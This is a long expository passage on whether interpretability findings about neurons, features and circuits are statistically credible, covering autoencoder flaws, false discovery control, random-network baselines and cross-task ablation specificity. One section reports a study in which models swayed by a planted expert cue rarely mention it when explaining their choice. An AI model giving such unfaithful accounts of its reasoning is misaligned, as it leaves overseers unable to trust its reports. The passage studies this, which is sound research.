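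One problem is splitting, where a dictionary divides one feature among several entries. Danilov and colleagues cite measurements averaging about 1.5 to 3 entries per feature, and use 2.5 as their working figure. If 2.5 entries share a feature's occurrences equally, each is active on 40% of them, and ablating one leaves the other 60% untouched. Splitting may explain some of their failed ablations. It could also affect the count of persona features, because several of the ten that Wang and colleagues found concern sarcasm. These features' directions are more alike than those of random features, though not identical.

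Absorption is a subtler fault. Suppose an autoencoder's dictionary has one entry for words beginning with S and another for the word "short". Because training penalises extra active entries, the "short" entry may also come to represent the initial S, leaving the general entry inactive on that word. A researcher who labelled the general entry "begins with S" would then find unexplained exceptions. Ablating the general entry would have no effect on "short", even if the model was using the word's first letter.

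The dictionary also depends on the random values from which training starts. In 2025, Paulo and Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same data from Llama 3 8B, changing only these values. In dictionaries with 131,000 entries, only about 30% of the features were shared between runs. A feature that appears in one dictionary but not another may still correspond to a direction that affects the model, but its presence in a single dictionary isn't enough to show that it is one of the network's basic parts.

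Also in 2025, Heap and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to untrained networks with random weights and found features that automated tests rated about as interpretable as those from trained networks. These untrained networks have learned nothing, so the features presumably reflect patterns in the text or the method itself. This is another reason to distrust an attribution based only on a readable label. An attribution based on steering or ablation is more trustworthy, because an untrained network has no learned behaviour for the feature to control.

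Researchers can respond to splitting by treating several features as one unit. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) took the most active features at each position in a prompt and linked those in neighbouring layers whose activations had a correlation above 0.9. They discarded features that were active on more than 1% of ordinary text. The remaining linked features formed groups, such as one for China and another for capital cities.

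When the researchers removed the China group and amplified the Nigeria group, Gemma 2 2B answered questions about China as if they were about Nigeria. In tests with ten countries, changing the country worked 96% of the time, changing the type of fact worked 93% of the time, and changing both worked 90% of the time. With only the most influential feature from each group, the rates were 83%, 83% and 75%. This suggests that the information is spread over several features. However, the groups may have done better partly because intervening on a group changes the network more, and because the researchers selected the groups by hand after seeing their effects.

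The method worked less well for verbs. Changing which verb the model transformed worked 48% of the time, and changing the transformation, for instance from past tense to synonym, worked only 23%. The verb groups were also not very specific. Removing them reduced accuracy on other verb questions from 100% to 63%, but also reduced accuracy on translation to 64% and on country facts to 73%. By contrast, removing the country groups left accuracy on verbs at 100% and on translation at 93%. Grouping features can therefore produce a fairly specific unit for one task and a general-purpose one for another.

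The features' published descriptions were unreliable too. None of the groups from prompts about Spain contained a feature whose description mentioned Spain, and some groups for the word "beautiful" included features described as being about Scotland. Deng and colleagues had to identify each group by changing it and seeing what happened.

Sparse autoencoders and feature groups both reinterpret a network after training. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, instead trained networks that should be easier to divide from the start. They forced most of the weights to be zero, leaving as few as one in 1,000 nonzero, so that each neuron could connect to only a few others. They trained the networks on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a piece of text.

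For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could perform it with every other part of the model held at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to describe completely. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has opened, and another detects whether it is single or double. An attention head then uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end. This explains the steps from input to output, as a claim about function must.

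Gao and colleagues also used an explanation of this kind to predict a mistake. A model decided whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. This average should weaken as the text gets longer, so they predicted that the model would start to treat nested lists as simple ones. It did, and so did similarly capable ordinary models. A successful prediction about new inputs is stronger evidence for a function claim than another ablation on the original task.

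Even in these models, some components have more than one role. The four main parts of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only nine of them. When Gao and colleagues tested the parts of their circuits on general Python code, some responded to only one thing and others did not. They chose which circuits to explain in detail because those circuits seemed simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

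Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim give a less selective picture by testing individual weights. In Gao and colleagues' sparse model, 15% of the non-zero weights had a short rule that reliably described where they mattered. In a fairer comparison, between two models of the same design trained on simple stories, the figures were 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the ordinary one. Sparsity clearly helps, especially among the weights with large effects, about a quarter of which passed in the sparse models. But most of the remaining weights have no short description that passes.

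Gao and colleagues found that, among models of a given size, sparser ones were easier to interpret but worse at predicting code. They had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the models interpretable, and they consider such models unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. As an alternative, they propose training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned translations between the activations of the two. The results are preliminary, and an attribution made this way would depend on the translation as well as the circuit, because a neuron with one role in the sparse model may correspond to a pattern spread across many neurons in the ordinary model, which is the one people use.

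## Does a long list of effects make each one less credible?

Charney and English treated the many traits linked to MAOA as a reason to doubt each link, while Fowler and Dawes expected a serotonin gene to have many effects. Who is right depends on how many of the effects are real and how easily false ones get onto the list, and a single calculation can include both factors.

### The share of positive findings that are true

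Suppose researchers test one gene, or one neuron, against many behaviours. It really affects R of them and has no effect on the other N. Power is the probability that a test detects a real effect. The threshold, such as 0.05, is the probability that a test reports an effect where there is none. On average there will be R × power true positives and N × threshold false ones, so:

share of positives that are true = (R × power) ÷ (R × power + N × threshold)

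*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) uses this kind of reasoning to argue that in most study designs a claimed finding is more likely to be false than true. *Effectiveness of strategies to increase the validity of findings from association studies* points out that the same arithmetic applies to medical tests. If a disease is rare, most people who test positive do not have it, even if the test is fairly accurate.

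The table applies the formula to 10,000 behaviours, the number in Charney and English's thought experiment.

| Real effects | Threshold | Power | True positives | False positives | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.05 | 80% | 16 | 499 | 3% |
| 20 | 0.000005 | 10% | 2 | 0.05 | 98% |
| 2,000 | 0.05 | 80% | 1,600 | 400 | 80% |

In the first case, almost all of the 515 entries on the list are wrong. The stricter threshold in the second case removes nearly all the false positives but misses 18 of the 20 real effects. (With the first case's sample size, the stricter threshold would give about 4% power instead of 10%, and 94% of positives would be true.) The third case uses the same permissive threshold as the first and produces a list almost four times as long, but each entry is far more credible because many more of the effects are real.

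*Malaria protection due to sickle haemoglobin depends on parasite genotype* gives a shorter form of the calculation, in which the odds that a positive is true equal the prior odds times power divided by the threshold. In the first case the prior odds are 20 to 9,980, and 0.80 ÷ 0.05 is 16, so the odds after a positive result are 320 to 9,980, or about 1 to 31. The formula does not include the number of tests, so testing 100,000 behaviours of which 200 are real would also give a 3% chance that a positive is true.

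Running only one test does not make a positive result credible. *Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans* considers a genetic variant picked at random and tested once, with a p-value of exactly 0.05. The result needs no correction for multiple tests, but it would be absurd to believe it, because there was almost no reason to expect an association. The usual threshold of 0.05 makes sense only if the prior odds are between even and about 10 to 1 against. At 10 to 1 against, with 80% power, 62% of positives would be true.

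Real prior odds can be far worse. According to *The genetic aspects of multiple sclerosis*, perhaps 100 of about 10 million common variants influence the disease, so the odds against a randomly chosen variant doing so are about 100,000 to 1. With 80% power and a significance threshold of 0.05, only about one positive in 6,250 would be true. With the same power and the genome-wide threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸, the odds that a positive is true would be about 160 to 1 in favour.

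### How many real effects are enough?

Real pleiotropy makes each effect claim more credible because it raises the prior odds. But with 80% power and a threshold of 0.05, a gene has to affect about 6% of the behaviours tested for half of the positive results to be true. In the biobank study of up to 1,167 traits, the median region of DNA was linked to six, or about 0.5%. At that rate, only about 8% of positive results would be true. The biobank study must have missed many small effects, so the real rate is probably higher, but a candidate-gene study would rarely detect those effects either. Pleiotropy on this scale is therefore not enough to make a result at the 0.05 level convincing.

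Effects attributed to neurons may be more credible. In the small network that computed 100 features with 50 neurons, each neuron served 10 to 12 features. If a neuron served 12 of 100 behaviours, the same test would give a share of 69%. Nobody knows whether neurons in large models serve a similar proportion of the behaviours that researchers choose to study.

The third case in the table also assumes that the 2,000 effects are as easy to detect as the 20. A gene that influences many behaviours may influence each only slightly, as the polygenic view suggests. If power were 10% instead of 80%, the list would contain 200 true positives and 400 false ones. Only a third of it would be true, though that is still about ten times the share in the first case.

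Readers can learn little from a list's length about which case applies unless they know how many tests produced it. Charney's list for a single MAOA variant has about 50 entries. If researchers had tested 1,000 traits at the 0.05 level, chance would produce about 50 positives, and the list would be no evidence that the variant does anything. If they had tested 100, chance would account for at most about five, and roughly 90% of the entries would be true. Because many null results went unpublished, nobody can tell which of these is closer to the truth.

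Charney's argument from breadth therefore needs an additional premise, a limit on how many real effects one variant can have. A limit of 20 would mean that at least 30 of the 50 entries are false, but no such conclusion follows if hundreds of effects are possible. The two sides disagreed largely about this limit, which can't be determined from the list itself.

### What replication adds

Replication can distinguish a long list of real effects from a long list of flukes. If researchers repeated every positive test from the table on new people, with the same power and threshold, 7% of the list would replicate in the first case (about 13 of the 16 real effects and 25 of the 499 false ones) and 65% in the third (1,280 real effects and 20 false ones). The findings that replicate would also be more credible. In the first case, the share of true findings would rise from 3% to 34% after one replication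 and to 89% after two.

Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, calculated how likely a relationship is to be real when at least a given number of identical studies find it. If there is one real relationship for every ten false ones, and at least three of ten studies find an association, it has a 90% chance of being real when each study has 80% power, and a 74% chance when each has 20%. If only about one relationship in 10,000 is real, the chance is below 1% at either level of power.

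Moonesinghe and colleagues also cite a survey of 600 reported associations between genes and common diseases. Researchers had studied 166 of them at least three times, and only six replicated consistently. This result looks much more like the first case in the table than the third, although small replication studies also miss real effects. Moonesinghe and colleagues assumed no selective reporting, but selective reporting can create the appearance of replication.

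A single success can mislead even without selective reporting. A team of economists tested 415 genetic variants against eight outcomes, including income and happiness, in Icelandic data. Chance alone would produce about three p-values below 0.001 in 3,320 tests, and the team followed up its three strongest results. One of them, an association between the SSADH gene and a measure of education, was about as large in a second sample (p = 0.02). The gene also had a plausible role in cognition. But the association did not appear in a further sample of 7,357 Americans. If all three original results were due to chance, there was about a 7% chance that at least one would reach significance again in the same direction.

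### Credible effects can make a component less specific

A longer list of effects does weaken the claim that a gene matters more for voting than for other behaviours. Spence and colleagues measure specificity as a gene's squared effect on one trait divided by the total of its squared effects across all traits. A gene with 20 equal effects has a specificity of 0.05 for each trait, and a gene with 2,000 equal effects has a specificity of 0.0005. Going from the first case in the table to the third therefore makes each effect claim about 26 times as credible but each specificity claim 100 times weaker.

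A stricter threshold does not help if the effects are real and broad. With 2,000 real effects, a threshold of 0.000005 and 10% power, the list would have 200 entries, almost all of them correct. The gene would be just as unspecific, but would appear to have only a tenth of its effects. With a permissive threshold, a gene with 20 real effects would appear to have 515, so a long list produced this way is poor evidence that a gene is unspecific.

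These figures assume equal effects. If a gene had an effect of 10 units on voting and 0.1 units on each of 1,999 other behaviours, its specificity for voting would be 100 ÷ (100 + 19.99), or 0.83, despite the long list.

### Searching a network for neurons and behaviours

Interpretability researchers often rank components by a score and keep the highest. If they keep the top 0.1% of 300,000 neurons, they will get 300 neurons whether or not any of them matters for the behaviour. If 30 neurons matter and all of them make the list, only 10% of the list is correct. Such a cut-off does not limit the share of false positives, because it fixes in advance how many neurons are kept.

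The selected neurons will also have impressive scores, even if none of the 300,000 matters. If the scores vary by chance along a bell curve, all of the top 300 will be at least about three standard deviations above the average, and the highest will be about 4.5 above it. If the scores depend only on which texts the researchers happened to use, the top 300 on different texts will include, on average, only 0.3 of the original 300.

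The other kind of search starts with the whole model and looks for behaviours. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five methods in which one AI model looks for patterns in what another does. One task was to find dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. None of the methods used statistical tests, so the searching model judged which patterns were real. The researchers then checked each reported pattern with 100 new queries. They estimated that between 40% and nearly all of the reported patterns were false, depending on the method.

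The team then reserved half of the queries for testing the proposed patterns and applied a correction that limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. This brought the rate close to its 10% target but reduced the number of true discoveries by an average of 36% for the same number of queries. A second method, which adapts to the number of patterns tested, recovered more true discoveries than comparable methods with the same target.

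The correction uses e-values, which are roughly what a $1 bet against the null hypothesis would have paid. For 20 hypotheses and a 10% target, a single finding needs an e-value of at least 200 to pass on its own, but if five findings all reach 40, all five pass. Each finding therefore needs less evidence when there are other strong findings, for the same reason that real pleiotropy makes an effect more credible.

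A pattern confirmed with new queries may still not generalise. Madras and colleagues note that a pattern may depend on how they wrote the prompts, and on some tasks the false discovery rate stayed above 10% after correction. They also studied the behaviours of whole models, so their results do not measure how often attributions to neurons or features are false.

### Convincing explanations of untrained networks

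More texts reduce sampling error, but they cannot rule out the possibility that the method would find convincing patterns in any network. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Parts of its brain seemed to respond in a standard analysis that did not correct for multiple tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes similar results from neural networks with random weights.

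The first demonstration used BERT, an early language model, with random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews. Some activation patterns correlated, at the 0.05 significance level, with whether a review was positive. As with the salmon, a correction for multiple tests would remove these weak correlations. But a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a label from a network's activations, also did better than guessing on sentences it had not seen.

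A probe can predict a review's sentiment from a random network's activations because these still differ from word to word. If "awful" produces one pattern and "superb" another, the probe can learn which goes with bad reviews, even though the network hasn't learned what either word means. The result will replicate on new reviews because the association between words and ratings is real, but it doesn't show that the network has learned to represent sentiment.

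The proposed remedy is to compare the trained network with many random ones. Researchers train the same kind of probe on the real model and on 100 copies with new random weights, then calculate:

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) ÷ 101

If no random copy matches the trained model, p is about 0.0099. Twenty copies are enough to bring p below 0.05, so the test need not require much compute.

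The comparison made a large difference in three experiments:

- **Sentiment.** With 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing. None did significantly better than probes on the random copies, although the trained model's advantage grew in the later layers.
- **Parts of speech.** Only the middle layers of BERT beat the random copies at identifying nouns, verbs and so on. The other layers also contain this information, but much of it was already present in the input.
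- **Places.** Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m. The initial representations of the names already accounted for about 45% of the variation. After random layers, the figure fell to about 38%, but the trained model's final layers did clearly better than that.

The third experiment shows that the test can support a claim as well as undermine one. Its conclusion is narrower than "the model represents geography", because most of the predictive information was already present in the first layer's input.

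These experiments used probes on whole layers, so they don't directly estimate how many attributions to single neurons are false. They also used recordings instead of interventions, but *The Dead Salmons* cites work in which causal methods also produced explanations for random networks.

An explanation can beat a random network without being the only one that fits. In an example from the appendix, a system copies its input, 0 or 1, to two parts, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. An explanation that includes only A predicts every output correctly, and so does one that includes only B. Neither more data of the same kind nor a stricter threshold will decide between them, but a different experiment can. If A is set to 1 when the input is 0, the output becomes 1, while the explanation that includes only B predicts 0.

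### Limiting false discoveries among features

Comparing a network with a random copy tests a whole method, but researchers may want to know which of several hundred features to believe. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, November 2025) proposed giving each feature an artificial counterpart, called a knockoff. A knockoff has the same correlations with the other features as the original, but contains no extra information about the label that researchers want to predict.

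Enkhbayar used a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features from one layer of Pythia-70m, and 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. The method needs more sentences than features, so Enkhbayar kept only the 512 most active features, chosen without using the labels. Choosing those that correlated best with sentiment would have favoured features that only appeared related to it.

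The next step was to train a classifier on the 512 features and their 512 knockoffs together. Each feature's score is the size of its weight in the classifier minus the size of its knockoff's weight. A feature with no information about sentiment is equally likely to have a positive or negative score. The number of strongly negative scores is therefore an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are due to chance.

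To keep the expected share of false discoveries to 10%, the method uses the lowest cut-off at which one plus the number of scores below the negative cut-off is at most 10% of the number above the positive one. The cut-off was 0.158, and 129 features passed. So at most 11 features can have scored −0.158 or lower, since (1 + 11) ÷ 129 is 9.3% and a twelfth would push it over 10%.

Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the 512 features carry information about sentiment and that the rest do not. The claim about the selected features is reasonable if the method's assumptions hold, but the claim about the rest goes too far. The procedure limits false discoveries but not missed ones, so a feature that isn't selected may have a weak signal. It may also duplicate another feature. Because the classifier uses all the features together, importance can be divided between two near-copies, and neither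 may beat its knockoff. This could be common, since sparse autoencoders often split one feature into several entries.

The 10% guarantee is also approximate, because Enkhbayar created the knockoffs by assuming that the features followed a multidimensional bell curve, whereas a typical sparse feature is zero most of the time. The study covered one layer, one task and one set of random values, and left out more than 98% of the dictionary. It reported the classifier's accuracy (77.4%) only on the sentences used to train it.

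Even a perfect guarantee would apply only to associations, not to what the model uses. The highest-scoring of the 129 features was active on 74% of the sentences, which suggests that it represents something much more general than sentiment. The third-highest was active on only 5%, yet the method counts both as discoveries.

### Would a control have had the same effect?

Interventions have a similar problem, because removing almost any component changes the output a little, and with enough texts researchers can detect even tiny effects. A statistically significant effect may therefore show only that the researchers disturbed the network. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) proposes that each such effect should have to be larger than the effect of a control that disturbs the network in a similar way but is unrelated to the variable in question.

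Eftekharizadeh's test case was whether models draw on the real cause of an answer when they explain it. The study added a sentence to multiple-choice questions in which an unnamed expert endorsed a wrong option. This made three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose that option. When asked why they had chosen it, two of the three mentioned the expert less than 2% of the time, and the third about 6%. The models might still have used the cue internally without mentioning it, and the study looked for this in three ways.

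| Evidence that the explanation uses the cue | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A few components account for much of the cue's effect on the explanation | Random components of the same kind from the same layers | The top components had 1.85 times the effect of the random ones, below the required factor of 2 |
| Copying activations from the answering stage changes the explanation | Activations from a run in which the expert endorsed a different option | The changes were nearly the same size, 0.194 and 0.189 |
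| A direction in the activations reveals which option the expert endorsed | A direction found in the same way after scrambling the labels | No model of the three passed |

In the second test, the donor's content made almost no difference. Both sets of activations disturbed the explanation, so a researcher who tried only the first set would have seen a clear effect and could easily have concluded that those activations had transferred information about the cue.

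The scrambled labels were most informative in Llama-3.2-3B, where the direction accounted for about 95% of the variation in the endorsed option. Removing it shifted the model's next-word probabilities by 0.28% of the shift from changing the cue. This effect was small but statistically clear, and larger than that of a random direction with similar geometry. But a direction from scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, and Eftekharizadeh had decided in advance that this share had to be reliably below 50%. Most of the effect therefore came from the procedure for finding directions, not from the identity of the cue.

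The other two models failed for different reasons. In Qwen3-1.7B the direction had no detectable effect, so there was no effect to compare with the control. In Qwen3-8B one effect was statistically significant but only about 0.01% as large as the effect of changing the cue.

A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed one version of the test, in which Eftekharizadeh replaced the cue's component along the direction instead of removing it. However, this changed the activations about three times as much as the scrambled control did and about 12 times as much as the random one, which could explain the larger effect. Removing the direction in the same model had a significant effect on the questions used to set up the study (0.18%), but not on those reserved for the final test (−0.06%).

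The controls are also imperfect. Scrambling the labels separately for each question changed which pairs of options appeared together, so the scrambled direction differed from the original in more than the cue's identity. The cue was ambiguous, because changing the endorsed option also changed whether the expert agreed with the answer the model had to explain. Each direction test edited the activations at a single position, so it would miss a mechanism spread over several positions. Eftekharizadeh therefore treats a failed control as leaving the claim "not established", and does not conclude that the explanations ignore the cue.

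## Does a component matter more for the named behaviour than for others?

A component may affect the behaviour it is named after more than a control does, yet affect other behaviours just as strongly. Researchers have to measure those other behaviours to find out whether the component matters more for the named one. Several teams did this in 2026, but they removed different kinds and numbers of components, which is the main reason their results look contradictory at first.

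### The cross-task test

Suppose researchers have a list of the components that a model uses for each of several tasks. They ablate the components listed for task A and record how much accuracy on A falls. Then they restore those components, ablate the ones listed for task B, and measure accuracy on A again. If ablating B's components lowers accuracy on A as much as ablating A's own does, it is misleading to call A's list "the components for A".

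Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, express the comparison as a specificity gap. If L(A, B) is the loss of accuracy on task A, in percentage points, after ablating the components for task B, and there are n tasks, then:

gap(A) = L(A, A) − (sum of L(A, B) over all other tasks B) ÷ (n − 1)

For example, suppose task A loses 50 points when its own components are removed, and 20, 10, 10, 5 and 5 points when those of five other tasks are removed instead. The average of the five is 10, so the gap is 40 points. But the average can hide an important exception. If the five losses were 60, 0, 0, 0 and 0, the gap would still be 38 points, even though removing one other task's components lowers A's score more than removing its own.

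The formula also compares different components on the same task, whereas a specificity claim compares different tasks for the same components. The two can disagree, as in this invented example:

| Components removed | Loss on addition | Loss on naming colours |
|---|---|---|
| Those for addition | 60 points | 60 points |
| Those for naming colours | 10 points | 70 points |

The gap for addition is 50 points (60 − 10), but the addition components are not specific to addition, because they damage colour naming just as much. Averaged over all tasks, the two comparisons always give the same figure, which is 30 points here. The average gap is therefore a fair measure of how specific a model's components are in general, but the gap for one task does not show whether that task's components are specific to it.

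### Blocks and heads recur, neurons are specific

Li and Subramani tested five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. The six tasks were adding two-digit numbers, evaluating logical expressions, working out which of two named people receives an object, choosing an object's colour after reading a description, and answering two sets of multiple-choice science questions, ARC Easy and ARC Challenge.

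They scored every component on each of 1,000 examples of a task. The circuit for the task contained every component that scored in the top 10% on at least half of the examples. They set this circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. They did this once with attention heads and whole blocks of neurons as the components, and once with individual neurons.

They also used two scoring methods that approximate activation patching. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over several points between a prompt and an altered version of it. Relevance patching (RelP) needs only one backward pass but changes the rules for calculating the gradient.

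| Components | Scoring method | Share of an example's circuit that is also in the task's circuit (median) | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

A model uses nearly the same heads and blocks for one sum as for another, but removing the heads and blocks used for a different task hurts addition almost as much as removing its own. By contrast, removing a task's own neurons hurts that task much more than removing another task's neurons, but a task's own neurons are only a small part of what the model uses on any one example.

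The size of the circuits explains much of the result for heads and blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 blocks of neurons, so the top 10% of these components is about 24. With EAP-IG, the addition circuit consisted of 24 of the 26 blocks. Removing almost every block would cripple the model on any task, so a gap near zero was almost inevitable. Li and Subramani also compared each circuit with random components of the same number and kind, but for this circuit there were only two other blocks to choose from.

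Smaller sets of heads and blocks sometimes mattered more for their own task than for others. When Li and Subramani limited each circuit to the top 1%, this was true of the addition circuit in most models. They also removed only the components that were in one task's circuit but not in another's. Removing those exclusive to addition eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the remaining tasks, removing the exclusive components hurt other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more.

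Some components that all the tasks share may have one general function. In Llama-3.2-3B, the six circuits shared 14 blocks and three heads. One of these heads directed 34% of its attention to the digits in addition problems and 47% to the names in sentences about two people. Both shares were higher than those of at least 97% of the model's heads. "Finds the informative words" would describe this head better than the name of any of the six tasks, although this observation comes from only 16 prompts per task.

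The neuron circuits were only relatively specific. In Gemma 2 2B, removing a task's own neurons eliminated all accuracy on addition and 55% to 72% of accuracy on the colour and science tasks, but removing another task's neurons still eliminated 26% to 31% on average. The circuits ranged in size from about 170 neurons for ARC Challenge to about 6,900 for the colour task. This makes the ARC Challenge result more impressive, because removing its small circuit damaged that task more than removing most of the much larger ones did.

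A neuron circuit can explain less when few of its neurons recur across examples. On the task about two people, removing the recurring neurons did not reduce accuracy. Li and Subramani found the same with features from sparse autoencoders. Removing the 256 features that recurred across examples left accuracy at 100%, but removing the top features for each example made the right name at least 160,000 times less probable. They concluded that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from example to example.

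Features were also about as specific as neurons on the other tasks. The average gap in Gemma 2 2B was 28.3% of the original accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. The feature circuits needed about a tenth as many units and recurred somewhat more. Sparse autoencoders may therefore reduce the number of units in an attribution without making it more specific.

The contrast between blocks and neurons also holds with mean ablation, which replaces activations with their average instead of zero. The gaps were 1.6 and 6.9 points for heads and blocks, and 36.1 and 30.7 points for neurons.

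The scoring method affected which components were in a circuit more than the task did. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components in both divided by the number in either. For heads and blocks, the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while the circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. If each circuit had 100 components, the two methods' circuits for the same task would share about 37, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks would share about 72.

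Some of that 0.56 is unavoidable, since any two sets of 24 blocks out of 26 must share at least 22. But the neurons the two methods picked for the same task had an overlap of only 0.16, and both neuron circuits still had large specificity gaps. So a model can have several quite different sets of neurons that are specific to addition, and passing the test does not show that a set is the only one.

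### Neurons for language, reasoning and law

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested broader categories in six larger models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They grouped 46 tasks into four domains: language (8 tasks), formal reasoning such as arithmetic and code (20), physical reasoning (9) and social reasoning (9). Neuroscientists associate each domain with a different network in the human brain.

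Each task consisted of pairs of prompts with opposite answers, such as one about "the keys" and one about "the key". Han and colleagues used attribution patching to find the 0.1% of neurons that contributed most to each task (1,311 to 2,523 neurons, depending on the model). They then ran the model on a different task, but replaced those neurons' activations with the ones they would have had on the other prompt in the pair.

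Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and 2.5 points when they did not.

| Domain the neurons came from | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

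Language neurons were the most selective, with a ratio of about 44 to 1 before rounding. For social reasoning, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

Han and colleagues never tested a task's neurons on that task, because they considered the result certain. Their experiment therefore supports claims about domains but not about tasks. If the neurons for subject-verb agreement also disrupt the choice between "this hat" and "these hats", that is evidence for a set of language neurons, but against the claim that those neurons are specific to subject-verb agreement.

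Tasks in the same domain also tend to use similar words, which could make their neurons overlap without any shared reasoning. Han and colleagues found that grouping the tasks by prompt similarity matched the four domains much less closely than grouping them by neurons. The best similarity measure scored 0.39, compared with 0.78 for neurons, where 1 is a perfect match. They also ran their analysis on GPT-2, which can do the language tasks but not the others, and found that only the language tasks separated from the rest. This suggests the method does not produce four domains automatically. But GPT-2 usually gave the same answer to both versions of a reasoning prompt, so there was little reasoning for the method to locate.

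A shared format is another possible explanation. Seven of the nine physical tasks showed the model two solved examples and asked it to label a third. Neurons that respond equally to both versions of a prompt would score low, so responding to the format alone would not get a neuron selected. But neurons that help match a case to one of the labels in the examples could score high on all seven tasks without having anything to do with physics.

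In *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three sets of legal questions with mathematics, medicine, everyday physical reasoning and translation in seven models. When they set the top 0.5% of neurons for each task to zero, accuracy on that task usually fell to nearly zero. Removing the same number of random neurons usually lowered accuracy much less, though in Gemma-3-12B accuracy on one legal test still fell from 39.8% to 7.4%.

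In three models, removing the neurons listed for one task left the other tasks largely unaffected. In the two Qwen3 models, nearly every task collapsed whichever task's neurons the researchers removed, and Olmo-3 and Llama-3.1-8B did only slightly better. The researchers then left out the neurons that appeared on all seven lists. GPT-OSS-20B had none of these, and Llama-3.1-8B had 2,055, out of 5,570 on each list. In every model, removing the remaining neurons damaged mainly the task whose list they came from. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) describes a similar result after excluding neurons common to several tasks.

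In Qwen3-8B, only 316 of the 5,529 neurons were on every list, so about 6% of the set caused most of the damage to other tasks. In Gemma-3-12B, 14% were on every list, but removing the full set hardly affected other tasks. A neuron's presence on many lists therefore doesn't reliably predict how much damage removing it does.

Discarding the unspecific neurons did not guarantee a specific result. The researchers discarded only neurons that were on all seven lists, so a neuron that mattered for five or six tasks would have remained. If there had been many of these, performance on the other tasks would still have fallen. The procedure cannot rule out an effect on a task outside those seven.

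Low starting scores are a more serious problem, because a task with almost no accuracy to lose will look unaffected whatever the researchers remove. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the three models that looked specific from the outset, answered only 5% of the medical questions and 11% of the physical ones correctly before any ablation. The physical questions have two options, so guessing would give about 50%, and the model was probably failing to answer in the expected format. Removing its neurons for the physical task raised the score to 23%. Gemma-4-E4B, another of the three, started below 1% on the same questions. The evidence from Gemma-3-12B and the Qwen3 models is stronger because most of their starting scores were much higher.

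### Why the studies differ

| Study | What the researchers ablated | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Subramani | Heads and blocks that recur across a task's examples | Set to zero | Average gap of 0.7 or 5.4 points |
| Li and Subramani | Neurons that recur across a task's examples, often thousands | Set to zero | Average gap of 29.4 or 26.8 points |
| Han and colleagues | Top 0.1% of neurons for a task | Replaced with values from the opposite prompt | Loss of 25.9 points within a domain and 2.5 across domains |
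| Onami and colleagues | Top 0.5% of neurons, except those on all seven lists | Set to zero | Large loss on the neurons' own task, small losses on others |

The more components researchers remove, the less specific the damage becomes. When Han and colleagues removed the top 0.05% of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B, the loss was 15.0 points within a domain and 1.2 points across domains, a ratio of about 13. When they removed the top 5%, the losses were 43.0 and 16.6 points, a ratio of 2.6. Onami and colleagues found that removing the top 1% ruined performance on every task, although removing the top 0.5% had caused specific damage in some models. Li and Subramani's gaps for neurons also shrank, to 18.1 and 14.8 points, when they built circuits from the top 30% of neurons instead of the top 10%.

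A claim that a model has neurons specific to arithmetic is therefore incomplete without the size of the set, because the highest-scoring neurons may be specific even if the next few thousand are not. The results for heads and blocks also don't prove that nothing inside a block is specific, since removing a block from a large model removes tens of thousands of neurons at once.

The type of ablation also affects the size of the loss. In Qwen2.5-32B, replacing language neurons' activations with those from the opposite prompt lowered scores on other language tasks by 19.6 points. Setting the same neurons to zero lowered them by 8.5 points, and mean ablation by 6.2. The replacement does more harm because it supplies false information. If the prompt is about "keys", zeroing a neuron removes some evidence for "are", while giving it the value for "key" adds evidence for "is". The 25.9-point loss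 is therefore not comparable with a loss from zeroing, and it overstates how much the model depends on these neurons.

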